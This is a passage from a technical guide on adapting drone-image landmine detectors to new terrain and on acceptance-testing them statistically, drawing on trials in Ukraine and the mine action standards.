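York and colleagues call the two detectors' performance comparable, and the mAP@50 scores are close, but the detector trained on synthetic images missed three times as many mines. Its recall of 88% is still impressive for a detector trained without real images, if the test photographs were real, as they presumably were. The abstract doesn't describe the test terrain, but the very high score of the detector trained on real images suggests that the test ground resembled the ground in its training images, so the result may not carry over to a new country.

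Harvey and LeBrun's detector found nearly all the submunitions in its test, but their training method combines rendered scenes with photographs of printed replicas, so the result does not show how well rendering works alone. The submunition would also look much smaller in images from a survey drone than in the test images, which were ordinary photographs and video frames, some from social media. Harvey and LeBrun warn that a detector trained on renderings will always get misleadingly good results on other renderings, because it has learned their artificial textures.

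Malizia and colleagues got their worst detector from plain renderings. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can make more natural-looking pictures, but *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recommends great caution in training on them. It cites a comparison on general images, in which classifiers trained on generated pictures consistently did worse than classifiers trained on real pictures retrieved from the generator's own training collection. The problem could be worse with mines, since a generator has probably learned from few photographs of a PFM-1 taken from above and may get the shape of its wings wrong.

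### Starting from a broadly trained network

A detector has a *backbone*, the part of the network that turns pixels into features such as edges, textures and shapes, and a smaller part that turns those features into boxes. A team can start with a backbone trained on millions of varied photographs, then train the detector to find mines. The team hopes that the backbone already represents objects in a way that depends little on soil or light.

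Almost all modern detectors start from weights trained on large general image collections, but this is not enough. Lekhak and colleagues tested 35 detectors that started this way, in most cases from COCO, and most still missed more than half of the American mines. RF-DETR-Large did better, perhaps because of its DINOv2 backbone.

Berndt and colleagues used a medium-sized RF-DETR, also with a DINOv2 backbone. Trained on 21 real images of military vehicles, it found about 20% of the vehicles in their test. A good backbone can help a detector learn more from each training image, but it can't replace those images.

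Training on mine images can also undo the benefit of pretraining. If a team trains the whole network for a long time on images from one field, the backbone may lose general features and learn ones that work only there. To check for this, the team can train one version with the backbone frozen and another with all layers trainable, then compare their recall at a site whose images were not used to train either.

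### Pasting mines onto local backgrounds

With unlabelled photographs of the right terrain, a team no longer has to invent the ground. It can cut inert mines out of its own pictures and paste them onto local soil and plants:

1. Photograph the inert mines from above, at several tilts and under a cloudy sky, and cut each one out along its outline.
2. Resize the cut-out to the ground sampling distance of the background. At 0.05 centimetres per pixel, a PFM-1 is 240 pixels wide, and on a background taken from 20 metres it has to be 22.
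3. Rotate it, match its brightness and sharpness to the background, and add a shadow pointing the same way as the others in the picture.
4. Blend the edge and lay some of the local grass over part of the mine.
5. Calculate the box from the part of the mine that remains visible.

Blending uses the formula

new pixel = α × mine pixel + (1 − α) × background pixel

where α is 1 inside the mine, 0 outside it and somewhere between along the edge. Without this step, every mine has a hard outline that no real object in the photograph has, and the detector can learn to find the outline. Pasting stones, tins and leaves in the same way makes the outline useless as a cue.

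York and colleagues found that pasted images gave the most robust detectors when their pixel size matched that of the final images. They also report that only the patch around the mine has to be realistic, even when the background is cluttered. Putting a mine in an unlikely part of the scene apparently doesn't matter much if its size, edges and light look right. Their abstract gives no score for pasted images alone, so we don't know how much of the 88% recall is due to them.

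Kunichik and Tereshchenko also tried pasting, but between their own training images instead of onto new ground. Precision rose from 96.8% to 97.3% and recall fell from 96.4% to 94.8%, so they dropped the method. The whole experiment used only about 1,000 photographs, so the drop in recall could amount to just two or three mines. The test also did not use new terrain, where pasting should help most.

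The cut-outs should come from real inert mines where possible, since replicas may be easier to detect. A team should also use many different cut-outs, because 50 cut-outs and 3,300 background tiles allow 165,000 combinations but only 50 views of a mine.

Photographs of suspected land are risky backgrounds for synthetic images because they may contain real mines. Suppose one hectare has 20 visible mines and gives 3,300 tiles. If the team pastes cut-outs of mines onto these tiles and labels only the cut-outs, it labels the 20 real mines as background. These mines may appear in fewer than 1% of the tiles, but they are the only examples of real mines on the land where the detector will be used, and it learns to ignore them.

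Backgrounds should therefore come from cleared land or other ground known to be safe. If the plants there are too short, the team can search the photographs of suspected land by eye and use only tiles where the soil is clearly visible, though some risk remains. Photographs of suspected land are safer for methods that need only average colour or texture, since a few small mines hardly affect an average.

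### Giving training images the look of the deployment terrain

*Style transfer* works in the opposite direction. It keeps the labelled training images and changes their appearance to resemble the new terrain. The simplest version matches the colours. For each colour channel,

new value = (old value − source mean) / source spread × target spread + target mean

where spread is the standard deviation. Suppose that the training soil has a mean brightness of 150 and a spread of 20, and the deployment soil has a mean of 90 and a spread of 30. Soil at 150 becomes 90, as it should. But a mine at 100 becomes (100 − 150) / 20 × 30 + 90 = 15, which is almost black. The mine's paint should not change so much because the soil is different. A team can avoid this by changing only the ground and leaving the mine's pixels alone, apart from a correction for light.

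More elaborate versions train two neural networks, a *generator* that redraws source images and a *discriminator* that learns to distinguish them from real target images. A second generator often translates the redrawn image back, and training penalises any difference from the original to preserve the content. The redrawn image keeps the source image's labels in the same positions.

Small objects can easily disappear in this process, because erasing a mine that fills a tiny part of the tile adds little to the penalty. If the target photographs come from safe ground, training even favors erasing mines, because the discriminator can use them to tell redrawn images from real ones. When a mine is erased, its box surrounds bare soil, and the detector learns to identify bare soil as a mine. A team that uses style transfer has to inspect the boxes afterwards, especially those around small and half-hidden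 mines.

No published study seems to show that style transfer improves detection in real photographs of mines. Pasting cut-outs of mines onto images of local ground gives much the same benefit and can go wrong in fewer ways, so style transfer makes most sense when the original images show something hard to paste, such as mines half buried in mud.

### Aligning features with a domain classifier

According to Lyu and colleagues, adversarial learning was the first approach to dominate deep-learning adaptation in remote sensing. It can operate on images, as in style transfer, or on the features inside the network. To align the features, a team adds a *domain classifier*, a small network that receives the features of an image and predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. Each training step has three parts:

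1. The detector processes labelled source images, which gives the usual detection loss.
2. The domain classifier receives features from both sets and learns to distinguish them.
3. The backbone changes so that detection improves while the domain classifier gets worse.

In symbols, the detector minimises

detection loss − w × domain loss

while the domain classifier minimises the domain loss. The weight *w* sets how strongly the backbone has to hide the origin of an image. If the classifier ends up guessing, the features contain no difference that it can use. This is an attempt to shrink the divergence term in the Ben-David bound.

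The bound also depends on how well any single model can do on both terrains, and aligning the features can make that best result worse. In SULAND, for example, 28% of the training frames contain a mine. If only 1% of the target images do, and the features of the two sets are perfectly aligned, the detector must report mines in the same share of images from each set. If that share is 28%, at least 27 of every 100 target images produce false alarms, and if it is 1%, the detector misses the mines in at least 27 of every 100 source images. A share between 1% and 28% divides the errors between the two sets.

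A team can reduce this conflict by adding background images to the source until mines are about as rare there as in the target. It can also align small patches instead of whole images, so that soil is compared with soil. But patches from the target have no labels, so the network may match a mine from the training terrain with a local leaf of similar size.

Lyu and colleagues also note that the source and target normally have the same number of categories. This can easily fail to hold at a survey site, which may have a type of mine that the training images lack. Alignment gives the detector no information about what that mine is, and may make the mine's features more like those of ordinary ground. Alignment has these problems and apparently has not been tested on mines, so it is a poor first choice for a survey team.

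### Training on the detector's own detections

*Self-training* uses the detector to label the new images. The team runs it on unlabelled photographs, keeps the boxes above a chosen confidence threshold as *pseudo-labels*, and trains on those images together with the original ones:

total loss = loss on source labels + w × loss on pseudo-labels

It can then repeat the process with the new detector. Lyu and colleagues describe this method as the other main approach in remote sensing, and researchers increasingly combine it with adversarial learning.

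The method depends on the detector already finding most of the objects. Suppose its recall on the new ground is 25% and the photographs show 100 visible mines. The 25 mines it finds become positive labels. The other 75 have no box, so training treats them as background and teaches the detector to ignore them. If its precision is 75%, about 8 false detections are also labelled as mines.

The 25 mines are probably easy ones, such as those on bare soil, that the detector could find anyway, while the 75 it needed to learn are in grass or shadow. Raising the confidence threshold gives cleaner positive labels but makes the main problem worse. If only 15 boxes on real mines remain, training treats the other 85 mines as background.

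SULAND offers indirect evidence of the damage such labels can do, since its original Italian labels contained only about half of the revised boxes. On Italian test images with the revised labels, Lekhak and colleagues' YOLOv8 models had a mean mAP@50 of 60.4% when trained on the original labels and 87.5% when trained on the revised ones. Missing boxes cannot explain the whole difference, because many of the original boxes were loose or contained no mine.

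The effect on the American images was smaller and less consistent. The smallest model scored 36.6% with the original labels and 30.7% with the revised ones, while the medium model rose from 33.7% to 48.6%. Human labelling mistakes also differ from a detector's. A person may forget to label a mine in one frame and label it in the next, whereas a detector that cannot recognise a mine in long grass tends to miss it in every frame. Self-training could therefore do more harm than these figures suggest.

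There are several ways to limit the harm:

- Treat high-scoring boxes as mines and the lowest-scoring areas as background, and leave everything in between out of the loss. This protects a missed mine only if the detector gave it at least a moderate score.
- Use the overlap between photographs. Each mine appears in about 20 of them, so if the detector finds it in three, its map position shows where to put a box in the other 17.
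- Have a person confirm the detections, cut out the confirmed mines and paste them onto safe ground. The rest of the photograph, with any mines that the detector missed, then never enters the training set.

Reviewing only the boxes removes the 8 false mines but doesn't find the 75 missing ones. To find those, someone has to search the whole photographs, which amounts to labelling them by hand.

### Updating normalisation statistics

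The cheapest adaptation changes no learned weights at all. Many detectors, including the YOLO models, contain *batch normalisation* layers, which put each feature on a standard scale:

normalised value = (value − mean) / spread

The layer then scales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. After training, it keeps using the mean and spread of the training images. At test time, a team can replace that mean and spread with values from unlabelled photographs of the deployment terrain, or with a mixture of the old and new values.

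Suppose a feature responds to dark edges. On the training gravel it has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, and a mine gives 5, so the normalised value for a mine is 3. The deployment terrain is full of shadows, which raise the mean to 5 but leave the spread at 1, and a mine there gives 8. If the detector still normalises with the training mean and spread, ordinary ground gets a value of 3, the same as a mine on the training terrain. Recomputing them on the deployment terrain brings the ground back to 0 and the mine to 3.

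Adapting the detector using image statistics from the new site works when the whole scene has shifted in the same way, for example because of a different camera or a low sun. It doesn't help the detector distinguish a mine from an unfamiliar object. It can also remove useful information. If the statistics come from a few pictures of a rubbish heap, the adapted detector treats the heap as typical and everything else as unusual.

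Some software recalculates the statistics for every batch of tiles, so the result for one tile depends on which others are in the batch. It is better to calculate them once from several hundred tiles covering the whole site, then fix them before testing. The method doesn't suit every detector. DINOv2, for instance, uses layer normalisation, which calculates statistics separately for each image, so it has no stored values to replace.

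Evidence from real minefield photographs appears to be lacking here too. The team can easily test this by running the same detector with old and new statistics on any local images of inert mines, but if it has such images, it can also train on some of them.

### Fine-tuning on a small local set

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing detector on a few labelled images from the new terrain. The team would collect these images by laying inert mines on safe ground near the site. It uses a lower learning rate, perhaps a tenth of the original, so that each step changes the network less. It can train only the last layers first, then unfreeze the others if recall is still improving. It should stop when recall on a separate local plot no longer rises, because a network can quickly memorise a few dozen images.

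Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much recall a mine detector gains from a given number of local images. The nearest evidence concerns a related choice, whether to add synthetic images to a small real set. Berndt and colleagues trained RF-DETR on between 21 and 420 real images of military vehicles, with and without 420 rendered ones, and tested it on 320 other real images:

| Real training images | Recall, real only | Recall, with rendered images | Precision, real only | Precision, with rendered images |
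|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20% | 41% | 88% | 91% |
| 42 | 23% | 38% | 81% | 86% |
| 105 | 55% | 74% | 95% | 88% |
| 210 | 47% | 53% | 98% | 96% |
| 420 | 64% | 48% | 93% | 97% |

Adding rendered images doubled recall when there were only 21 real ones. With all 420 real images, it reduced recall by 16 points, and the detector missed 558 vehicles instead of 391. Berndt and colleagues conclude that synthetic images become less useful, and eventually harmful, as the number of real ones grows.

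Part of the reversal may come from how they trained the models. Each model trained on 25,000 images drawn at random from its training set, whatever the set's size. With 21 real images alone, the model trained on each one about 1,190 times, which encourages memorising. Adding the rendered images cut this to 57. With 420 real images, the number fell from 60 to 30, so the rendered images replaced half of the training on real images that were already varied enough to make use of it.

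Differences of several points may also be due to chance, since recall without rendered images fell from 55% to 47% when the number of real images doubled from 105 to 210. In the last row, precision rose as recall fell, which suggests that a lower confidence threshold might recover some of the missed vehicles. Vehicles are much larger than mines, so the point at which rendered images stop helping could be quite different for mines.

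Adding synthetic images is probably worthwhile for a team with a few dozen local photographs. A team with several hundred should train one detector with synthetic images and one without, then compare their recall on a local plot that appears in neither training set. It can also fix the share of local photographs in each training batch so that a large synthetic set doesn't dominate training.

### Keeping what the detector already knew

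A detector that improves on the new terrain may get worse on the old one, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. This matters even if the team never returns to the old terrain, because fine-tuning on a local set that contains only PFM-1s may reduce the detector's ability to find a PMA-2, and the site could have both.

The simplest protection is *replay*, which mixes old training images with the new. If a team has 300 local images and 6,000 old ones, and draws half of every batch from each set, each local image appears 20 times as often as each old one. Half of the training then uses the new terrain, while the other half still covers the old terrain and the other mine types.

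Without access to the old images, as when it has bought a detector from a company, the team can penalise large changes to the weights:

total loss = loss on local images + c × sum of (new weight − old weight)²

A larger *c* keeps the detector closer to the original, and freezing a layer has the same effect as an infinite *c* for that layer. Another option is to average the old and new weights after training:

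final weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × new weight

The team can try several values of *a* between 0 and 1 without retraining. None of these methods guarantees that the detector will still find every old type of mine. Evidence on forgetting in mine detectors is hard to find, so the team should measure recall for each type before and after fine-tuning, on both the old test images and the local plot.

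If fine-tuning improves recall for one type of mine and reduces it for another, the team can keep both the original and the fine-tuned detector and combine their boxes. If the thresholds stay the same, the pair will find every mine that either detector finds. Running both takes twice the computing time and, at worst, produces every false alarm from each.

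## Testing the detector on the deployment terrain

After adapting a detector to local images, a team still needs to know how many mines the detector will miss on the land the team is about to search. The team can measure this with an *acceptance test*, in which it runs the finished detector over a seeded area, where inert ordnance lies at recorded positions that the operators don't know.

The mine action sector already tests other equipment formally. *A Guide to International Mine Action Standards* (2009) lists a standard on testing and evaluating equipment. The U.S. Army's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 04-2-090A* (2015) gives detailed procedures for testing hand-held mine detectors, and *CWA 15044* (2004), an agreement published by the European standards body CEN, does so for demining machines. There appears to be no equivalent for detectors that search drone photographs.

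### Designing the test

The test area should be safe ground close to the deployment terrain, with the same soil, plants and debris. The organiser chooses and places the items much as for training images, but on a plot that contributed nothing to training, and preferably with different mine bodies. Somebody with no stake in the result should run the test:

1. Inspect the empty ground, and remove or map any scrap that could pass for ordnance.
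2. Lay the items at random positions, leave some blocks empty, and keep the list of positions sealed. The operators may know which types to expect, as they would after a non-technical survey, but not how many there are.
3. Let the items settle. Crowther and Shepel, in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems*, recommend at least a week, and preferably a month or more. On the Oklahoma field, researchers planted their items in March and began testing in June, according to Columbia News.
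4. Before the first flight, have the operators state in writing the model version, flight height, confidence threshold and rules for reviewing detections.
5. After the flight, collect two lists of coordinates from them by a fixed deadline, one with everything the detector reported and one with the points that remain after human review.
6. Compare both lists with the sealed positions.

If operators can change the threshold after learning where the mines are, they can lower it just far enough to detect the last mine and avoid any further false alarms. A threshold chosen this way fits that plot on that day and may do much worse in the next field. Lekhak and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their Italian thresholds for the American test. A survey team can avoid it by setting its threshold on a separate local practice plot.

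The organiser also has to decide in advance how close a reported point must be to a mine to count as a hit. If the distance is too generous, false alarms turn into hits by luck. With *F* false alarms per square metre scattered at random, the chance that at least one falls within *r* metres of a missed mine is

1 − e^(−Fπr²)

At 100 false alarms per hectare, this is 3% for a distance of 1 metre and 54% for 5 metres.

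Test targets have to be as hard to detect as the real mines. In *The Detection Problem*, Evans, Temple and Nelson describe how the US Army chose a metal detector in 1991. None of the candidates could find the low-metal targets, so steel was added to them until the detectors could pass. The Army then issued the winning detector as able to find low-metal mines, but in practice it could not. Mowing the grass before a drone test, or laying out clean replicas where the real mines are muddy, would also make a detector seem better than it is.

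The organiser should give results by mine type, vegetation and soil, but the groups quickly become small. If 60 items are split evenly across three mine types, two grass heights and two soils, each mine type has 20 items, but each of the 12 combinations has only five. The organiser should therefore decide beforehand which breakdown matters most and place enough items for it.

Test results should list items completely hidden by grass or soil separately. A detector that finds 40 of 50 visible mines has a recall of 80% on those mines, but if another 10 were hidden, it found only 67% of the mines on the plot. Reporting both figures separates the detector's performance on visible mines from what a flight over that vegetation can achieve.

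### When there is no local test site

A team may have no local test site if it works near a front line or where no authority will allow inert mines in. The usual substitute is *leave-one-site-out testing*. With five training sites, the team trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every site once. Each time, it must choose the threshold and all other settings without using the test site.

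Suppose the recalls at the five sites are 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.37. The mean of 0.71 describes none of the sites well. The 0.37 is the most useful number because it shows that the detector misses most of the mines on some ground, and the team can ask whether its deployment terrain resembles that site.

The detector could do worse on the deployment terrain than at any of the five test sites. If the deployment terrain were drawn at random from the same range of places as those sites, it would have a one in six chance of being the worst of the six. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 sites. But researchers don't choose sites at random. They pick ones that are safe, accessible and often close to home. The sites may also share the same camera, crew and inert mines, in which case the test doesn't show how the detector performs when those change. And if developers keep adjusting the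 model until all five scores improve, they no longer have an independent test.

Testing on contaminated land provides the most realistic ground, but the detector's recall remains unknown until clearance is complete. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) worked with two other UN agencies to test cameras, magnetometers and AI at Kamianka, a formerly occupied community in Kharkiv Oblast where explosive hazards include PFM-1s.

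### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public field results from these two years come from a comparison of two Norwegian People's Aid survey teams in August and September 2025. One team had the SpotlightAI detector, and the other examined drone images by eye. Each spent about 325 person-hours and outlined two confirmed hazardous areas. Kyaw Lin Htut reports that the team with the detector was 2.85 times as accurate.

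Accuracy here means the share of the assigned land that a team outlined as confirmed hazardous, which was 4.88% with the detector and 1.71% without. It does not measure recall, the share of mines found, because nobody knew how many mines the villages contained. The teams also surveyed different villages, and a single large minefield would raise a team's share whatever software it used. Drawing the outlines too generously would raise it too. The team with the detector spent 27 person-hours flying drones, twice as many as the other team. Kyaw Lin Htut acknowledges that the comparison does not establish causes. Having both teams search the same photographs would at least have removed the difference between villages.

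A British Army trial more closely resembled an acceptance test. Over several weeks, the organisers placed dozens of replica mines and other ordnance on varied terrain at a base in Essex, and operators searched for them with drones and AI tools. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* calls the trial a success and reports that the models could be retrained rapidly for new threats and environments, but gives no detection rates. UNDP's *UTTC Technology Week 2026 brings together Ukrainian and international innovators* (2026), which describes demonstrations at a Ukrainian testing complex in June 2026, doesn't give any either.

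*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* has the newest figures from a seeded field, but it compares sensors, and its analysts knew where to look. A 2024 trial therefore remains the most informative public test in which the operators had to find the items themselves.

### UNDP's trial of May 2024

UNDP had already run one trial in 2023. The test field covered 25 hectares and held 50 to 100 inert items, and participants had 72 hours to submit their results, according to *Ukraine is riddled with land mines, drones and Ai can help*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a member of the company behind SpotlightAI. The field was ten times as large as any area the company had attempted before. UNDP's *Innovative technologies could rid Ukraine of landmines in 10 years* reports that two of the seven technologies "consistently" detected surface-laid ordnance.

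The second trial took place in central Ukraine in May 2024, again with seven organisations, four of them Ukrainian. As Crowther and Shepel describe it, there were three areas:

| Area | Size | Items | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration area | Not stated | 4, two of them buried | Adjusting equipment |
| Imitation of a confirmed hazardous area | 1.44 hectares | 27 | Measuring detection in varied vegetation, trenches and flat ground |
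| Imitation of a suspected hazardous area | 5.75 hectares | 6 | Measuring, among other things, false detections on lightly contaminated land |

All the items were real ordnance without explosive. The organisers recorded each item's position by satellite and noted whether it was buried, half buried, hidden by plants or in the open. Each team had two days to fly over both areas. Every team used colour cameras, and some also used infrared cameras, magnetometers or other metal-sensing instruments.

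Crowther and Shepel publish percentages without counts, but for the 27 items only one set of counts fits them: 18 on the surface and 9 buried, or, divided by material, 14 metal and 13 plastic. The two most successful teams then compare as follows:

| Items | Team 4, colour cameras only | Team 7, colour cameras and magnetometer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 14 of 18 (78%) | about 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Buried | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
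| Metal | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Plastic | 8 of 13 (62%) | about 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All | 16 of 27 (59%) | about 17 of 27 (63%) |

The best surface result therefore came from a team using only cameras, though it led Team 7 by only about three items. More surprisingly, it also found two buried items, although a colour camera cannot see through soil. This was probably because the organisers could lay the items only the day before testing began. Crowther and Shepel think fresh soil and dead plants probably revealed some of the buried ones. Surface items were probably easier to spot too, since no grass had grown through them and no rain had splashed them with mud.

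The trial provides little evidence about false alarms. Metal scrap on the range added noise to the data and distorted the false-alarm calculations, and Crowther and Shepel give no rates. They recommend surveying a range for metal and surface debris before the next trial. Equipment faults, strong wind and wartime flight bans kept four of the seven teams from flying over the larger area, which should have been the best place to measure false alarms. One of the other three teams found the only PFM-1 in those 5.75 hectares, which is impressive but is a single detection.

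The 78% also reflects the whole service, including the pilots, the camera, the software and the people who checked the images, so it does not show what the detector alone would have found. It does not measure any loss from domain shift either, because there is no matching score from each team's training terrain.

Later accounts made the results sound better. UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* (2024) says the teams achieved "as high as 78%" for surface items, around 70% for metal and buried items and 62% for plastic ones. No team achieved all of these scores, which combine the best results of two teams. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes second phase of sensor testing for humanitarian demining* says the teams in general detected "over 78%" of surface explosives. Together, the seven teams did find every surface item, but a survey that used all seven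 would also have to deal with all their false alarms.

### How little a small test proves

Suppose that a detector's true recall is *R* and that it finds or misses each mine independently. The chance that it finds all *n* mines in a test is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or Rⁿ. A detector with a true recall of 90% has a 6% chance of a perfect score on 27 mines, so a perfect score does not quite rule it out at the usual 5% level. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest recall that is still compatible with a perfect test, the *95% lower bound*:

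lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector finds every mine in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 89.5% for 27 mines, 95% for 59 mines and 99% for 299 mines. For a single mine found, such as the PFM-1 in the larger Ukrainian area, the bound is 5%.

Any miss makes the test more demanding. This table shows how many mines a test needs to demonstrate a given recall:

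| Recall to demonstrate | No mine missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The organiser should fix the number of mines and the permitted misses in advance. Otherwise a team that misses one of 59 can keep adding mines until it passes. Good detectors also often fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 mines. With 93 mines and one permitted miss, the standard is the same, but the detector's chance of passing rises to 76%.

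The camera-only team in Ukraine detected 14 of 18 items, which gives a lower bound of 56% on the detection rate. The result is compatible with a service that finds 90% of surface items or one that finds only 60%.

### Five hundred frames of ten mines

In the formula, *n* is the number of mines, and entering the number of frames instead makes the lower bound far too high. Suppose a drone films ten mines, each in 50 frames, and the detector finds the mine in all 500. Entering *n* = 500 gives a lower bound of 99.4%, whereas the correct value, *n* = 10, gives 74%.

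The frames are not separate trials because whatever makes a mine easy or hard to see, such as its colour, its tilt or the grass around it, is nearly the same in all 50. Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ between results from the same group. If each group has *m* results, the *effective sample size* is

number of results / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation ρ is 1, every frame of a mine gives the same result as the first, so the 500 frames are equivalent to 10 independent trials. When ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 20. They are equivalent to 500 only when ρ is 0.

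For a survey, it makes sense to score the detector by mines on the map. The organiser can merge all detections of the same spot and count a mine as found if it appears in the final list. This gives higher recall than scoring each photograph separately, because the detector has several chances to find each mine, but it also combines the false alarms from all the photographs. The report should state which method the organiser used.

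Mines on the same plot are not fully independent either, because they share the same light, soil and grass conditions. If 60 mines lie on three plots of 20 and the correlation within a plot is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 21 independent mines. With the same correlation, spreading them over twelve plots of five raises that to about 43.

### Why precision does not carry over

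Precision falls as mines become rarer, even when the detector and the ground stay the same. With recall *R*, *D* mines per hectare and *F* false alarms per hectare, it is

precision = R × D / (R × D + F)

Take a detector with a recall of 0.8 and five false alarms per hectare, and suppose that all the ordnance is visible:

| Ground | Mines found, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
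| 27 items in 1.44 hectares, as in UNDP's smaller area | 21.6 | 7.2 | 75% |
| 10 mines in 1.44 hectares | 8 | 7.2 | 53% |
| 6 items in 5.75 hectares, as in UNDP's larger area | 4.8 | 28.8 | 14% |
| 1 mine in 100 hectares | 0.8 | 500 | 0.16% |

A supplier who tests a detector on a crowded plot can truthfully advertise a precision of 53% or 75%, but a buyer who uses it to search 100 hectares for a single mine will get 500 false alarms and have a one in five chance of missing the mine.

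How much this matters depends on how much work each false alarm causes. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each box can check 500 in about 42 minutes. If a deminer has to dig at each box, the same detector is useless. Evans and colleagues report that deminers in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo investigated 1,816,199 signals from a hand-held instrument that combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. They found 56,907 mines, a precision of 3.13%, or 32 excavations for every mine.

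The order in which a reviewer sees the detections also matters. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) compares methods of finding seven PFM-1 mines in images that record many narrow bands of colour. In a simulated review, the best method needed nine candidates to find all seven mines. Two others needed 22 and 38, and variants of a fourth needed thousands. Final recall would be the same for all of them, so reporting it alone would hide this difference. The paper recommends reporting how many candidates a person must review to find each target. The same count works for ordinary photographs if the reviewer starts with the detection that has the highest confidence score.

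Measuring false alarms takes more ground than measuring recall. If a detector raises no false alarms in *A* hectares, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*A* per hectare. Finding none on 1.44 hectares is compatible with a rate of 2.1 per hectare, or 208 over 100 hectares. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per hectare would take 30 hectares with no false alarms. Most of that ground can be empty, so the organiser needs more flying time but no more mines.

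### What a test report should state

The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* reports that the HALO Trust's AI achieves "around 70 per cent accuracy". That might be recall, precision or a score that combines them, on familiar ground or new. A buyer or a mine action authority cannot judge a detector from such a figure, and should ask for a report with at least the following:

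- **Organiser:** who ran and paid for the test, who knew the positions, and when the operators fixed their settings.
- **Ground:** the soil, plant height, debris, date and weather, how the plot differs from the deployment terrain, and where the training images came from.
- **Ordnance:** the number of each type and colour, whether they were inert mines or replicas, how long they had been outdoors, and how many were completely hidden.
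- **Flight:** the camera, height and ground sampling distance, along with any area that the team planned to fly and did not.
- **Software:** the model version, confidence threshold and matching distance, and any change the operators made after the first flight.
- **Detections:** the number found and the number laid for each mine type, vegetation and soil, with lower bounds and the number of separate plots.
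- **False alarms:** the number per hectare before and after human review, the area behind that number, and the hours the review took.
- **Misses:** a photograph of every mine that the detector or the reviewer missed.

The main result can then be reported in two sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "The detector found 51 of 60 visible PFM-1s on twelve plots (85%; lower bound 75% if the mines are independent). It raised 36 false alarms over 12 hectares, or 3 per hectare." An authority can use the photographs of the nine missed mines to check whether they lay in the kind of grass that covers the land it wants to search.

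## Using the detector in a minefield

The detector draws boxes around probable mines, but most photographs of suspected land will have no boxes. The team can act on a confirmed mine at once. A photograph without boxes is harder to interpret, even if the detector did well in testing, because the ground may be free of mines, plants or soil may hide them, or the detector may have missed them.

### What a detection can justify

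A detection that a reviewer has confirmed as a mine is direct evidence of contamination, much as if a surveyor had seen the mine through binoculars. The team can use it to outline a confirmed hazardous area, extend an existing outline, warn residents or call a disposal team. The detector does not have to find every mine to be useful in this way because, as Rabie and Basto point out, a survey needs enough information to set the boundaries of a hazardous area, not the location of every item inside it.

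Recall still affects where the boundary should go. If mines lie 5 metres apart in a long row and the detector misses each one independently, the chance that it misses the last *k* mines is (1 − recall)ᵏ. At a recall of 0.85, an outline that extends 5 metres past the last detected mine includes the end of the row 98% of the time. At a recall of 0.40, the same margin is enough only 64% of the time, and the team needs 25 metres to reach 95%.

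Removing the detected mines does not clear the field, because clearance also means removing ordnance that plants or soil hide from the camera. Rabie and Basto add that positions taken from drone images may not be precise enough for clearance work.

| Result | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mine | Outlining or enlarging a hazardous area, warning residents, planning clearance | Removing that mine and releasing the rest of the field |
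| Unclear detection | A lower flight, more interviews | Sending somebody to look on foot |
| No detection on ground like the test plot | One piece of evidence among several, weighed by the measured recall | Releasing land or shrinking an outline without other evidence |
| No detection on unfamiliar or overgrown ground | Marking the ground as unsearched | Any conclusion that mines are absent |

### What the standards allow

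The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) are the model for most national rules. The January 2026 revision of their standard on land release, IMAS 07.11, merged two older standards and was the first major revision since 2008, according to UNMAS's *One Humanity* (2026), a report on a meeting of national mine action directors.

Under the revision, an authority now releases land because the evidence meets nationally defined criteria, regardless of which activity produced it. Angela De Santis, who helped to draft the revision, told the meeting that this was its most important change. James Cowan, the head of the HALO Trust, called the standard a "permission structure" for acting on evidence, including by cancelling land that does not need clearing. To *cancel* land is to release it after non-technical survey, without searching the ground.

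Drone images can in principle help to get land released, but few authorities have a basis for judging them. Rabie Al Jawashi, whose organisation Free Fields first tried drones in Libya in 2016, told the same meeting that it was still unclear how to accredit drone survey, how much training its operators need, and whether it can be used on its own. Rabie and Basto report that authorities find it difficult to authorise remote sensing because the sector has no commonly accepted test protocol for it. Metal detectors are the only detection system with a dedicated protocol in the international standards. A GICHD working group has started one for remote sensing, and GICHD's *ITG meeting agenda* (2026) lists it on the programme for May 2026.

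Until that protocol exists, authorities have to rely on national criteria. Under a 2021 technical note, IMAS 07.11/03, national standards should describe specifically and clearly when an authority may cancel land, or reduce a hazardous area after technical survey. The note predates the revision, but such criteria are needed more now that the type of activity no longer determines whether land can be cancelled or reduced. For drone images, the criteria could include a minimum recall on local ground and a maximum plant height.

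GICHD's report on its 2025 innovation conference describes drone colour images as effective for detecting small surface-laid items under sparse, low vegetation. It also makes sustained human oversight a condition for using AI in mine action.

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in writing drones into its rules. A 2024 standard regulates the analysis of drone and satellite images in surveys (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*). A 2025 standard creates a category of drone pilots who search for explosive ordnance (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukraine officially introduces the specialty of UAV operators*).

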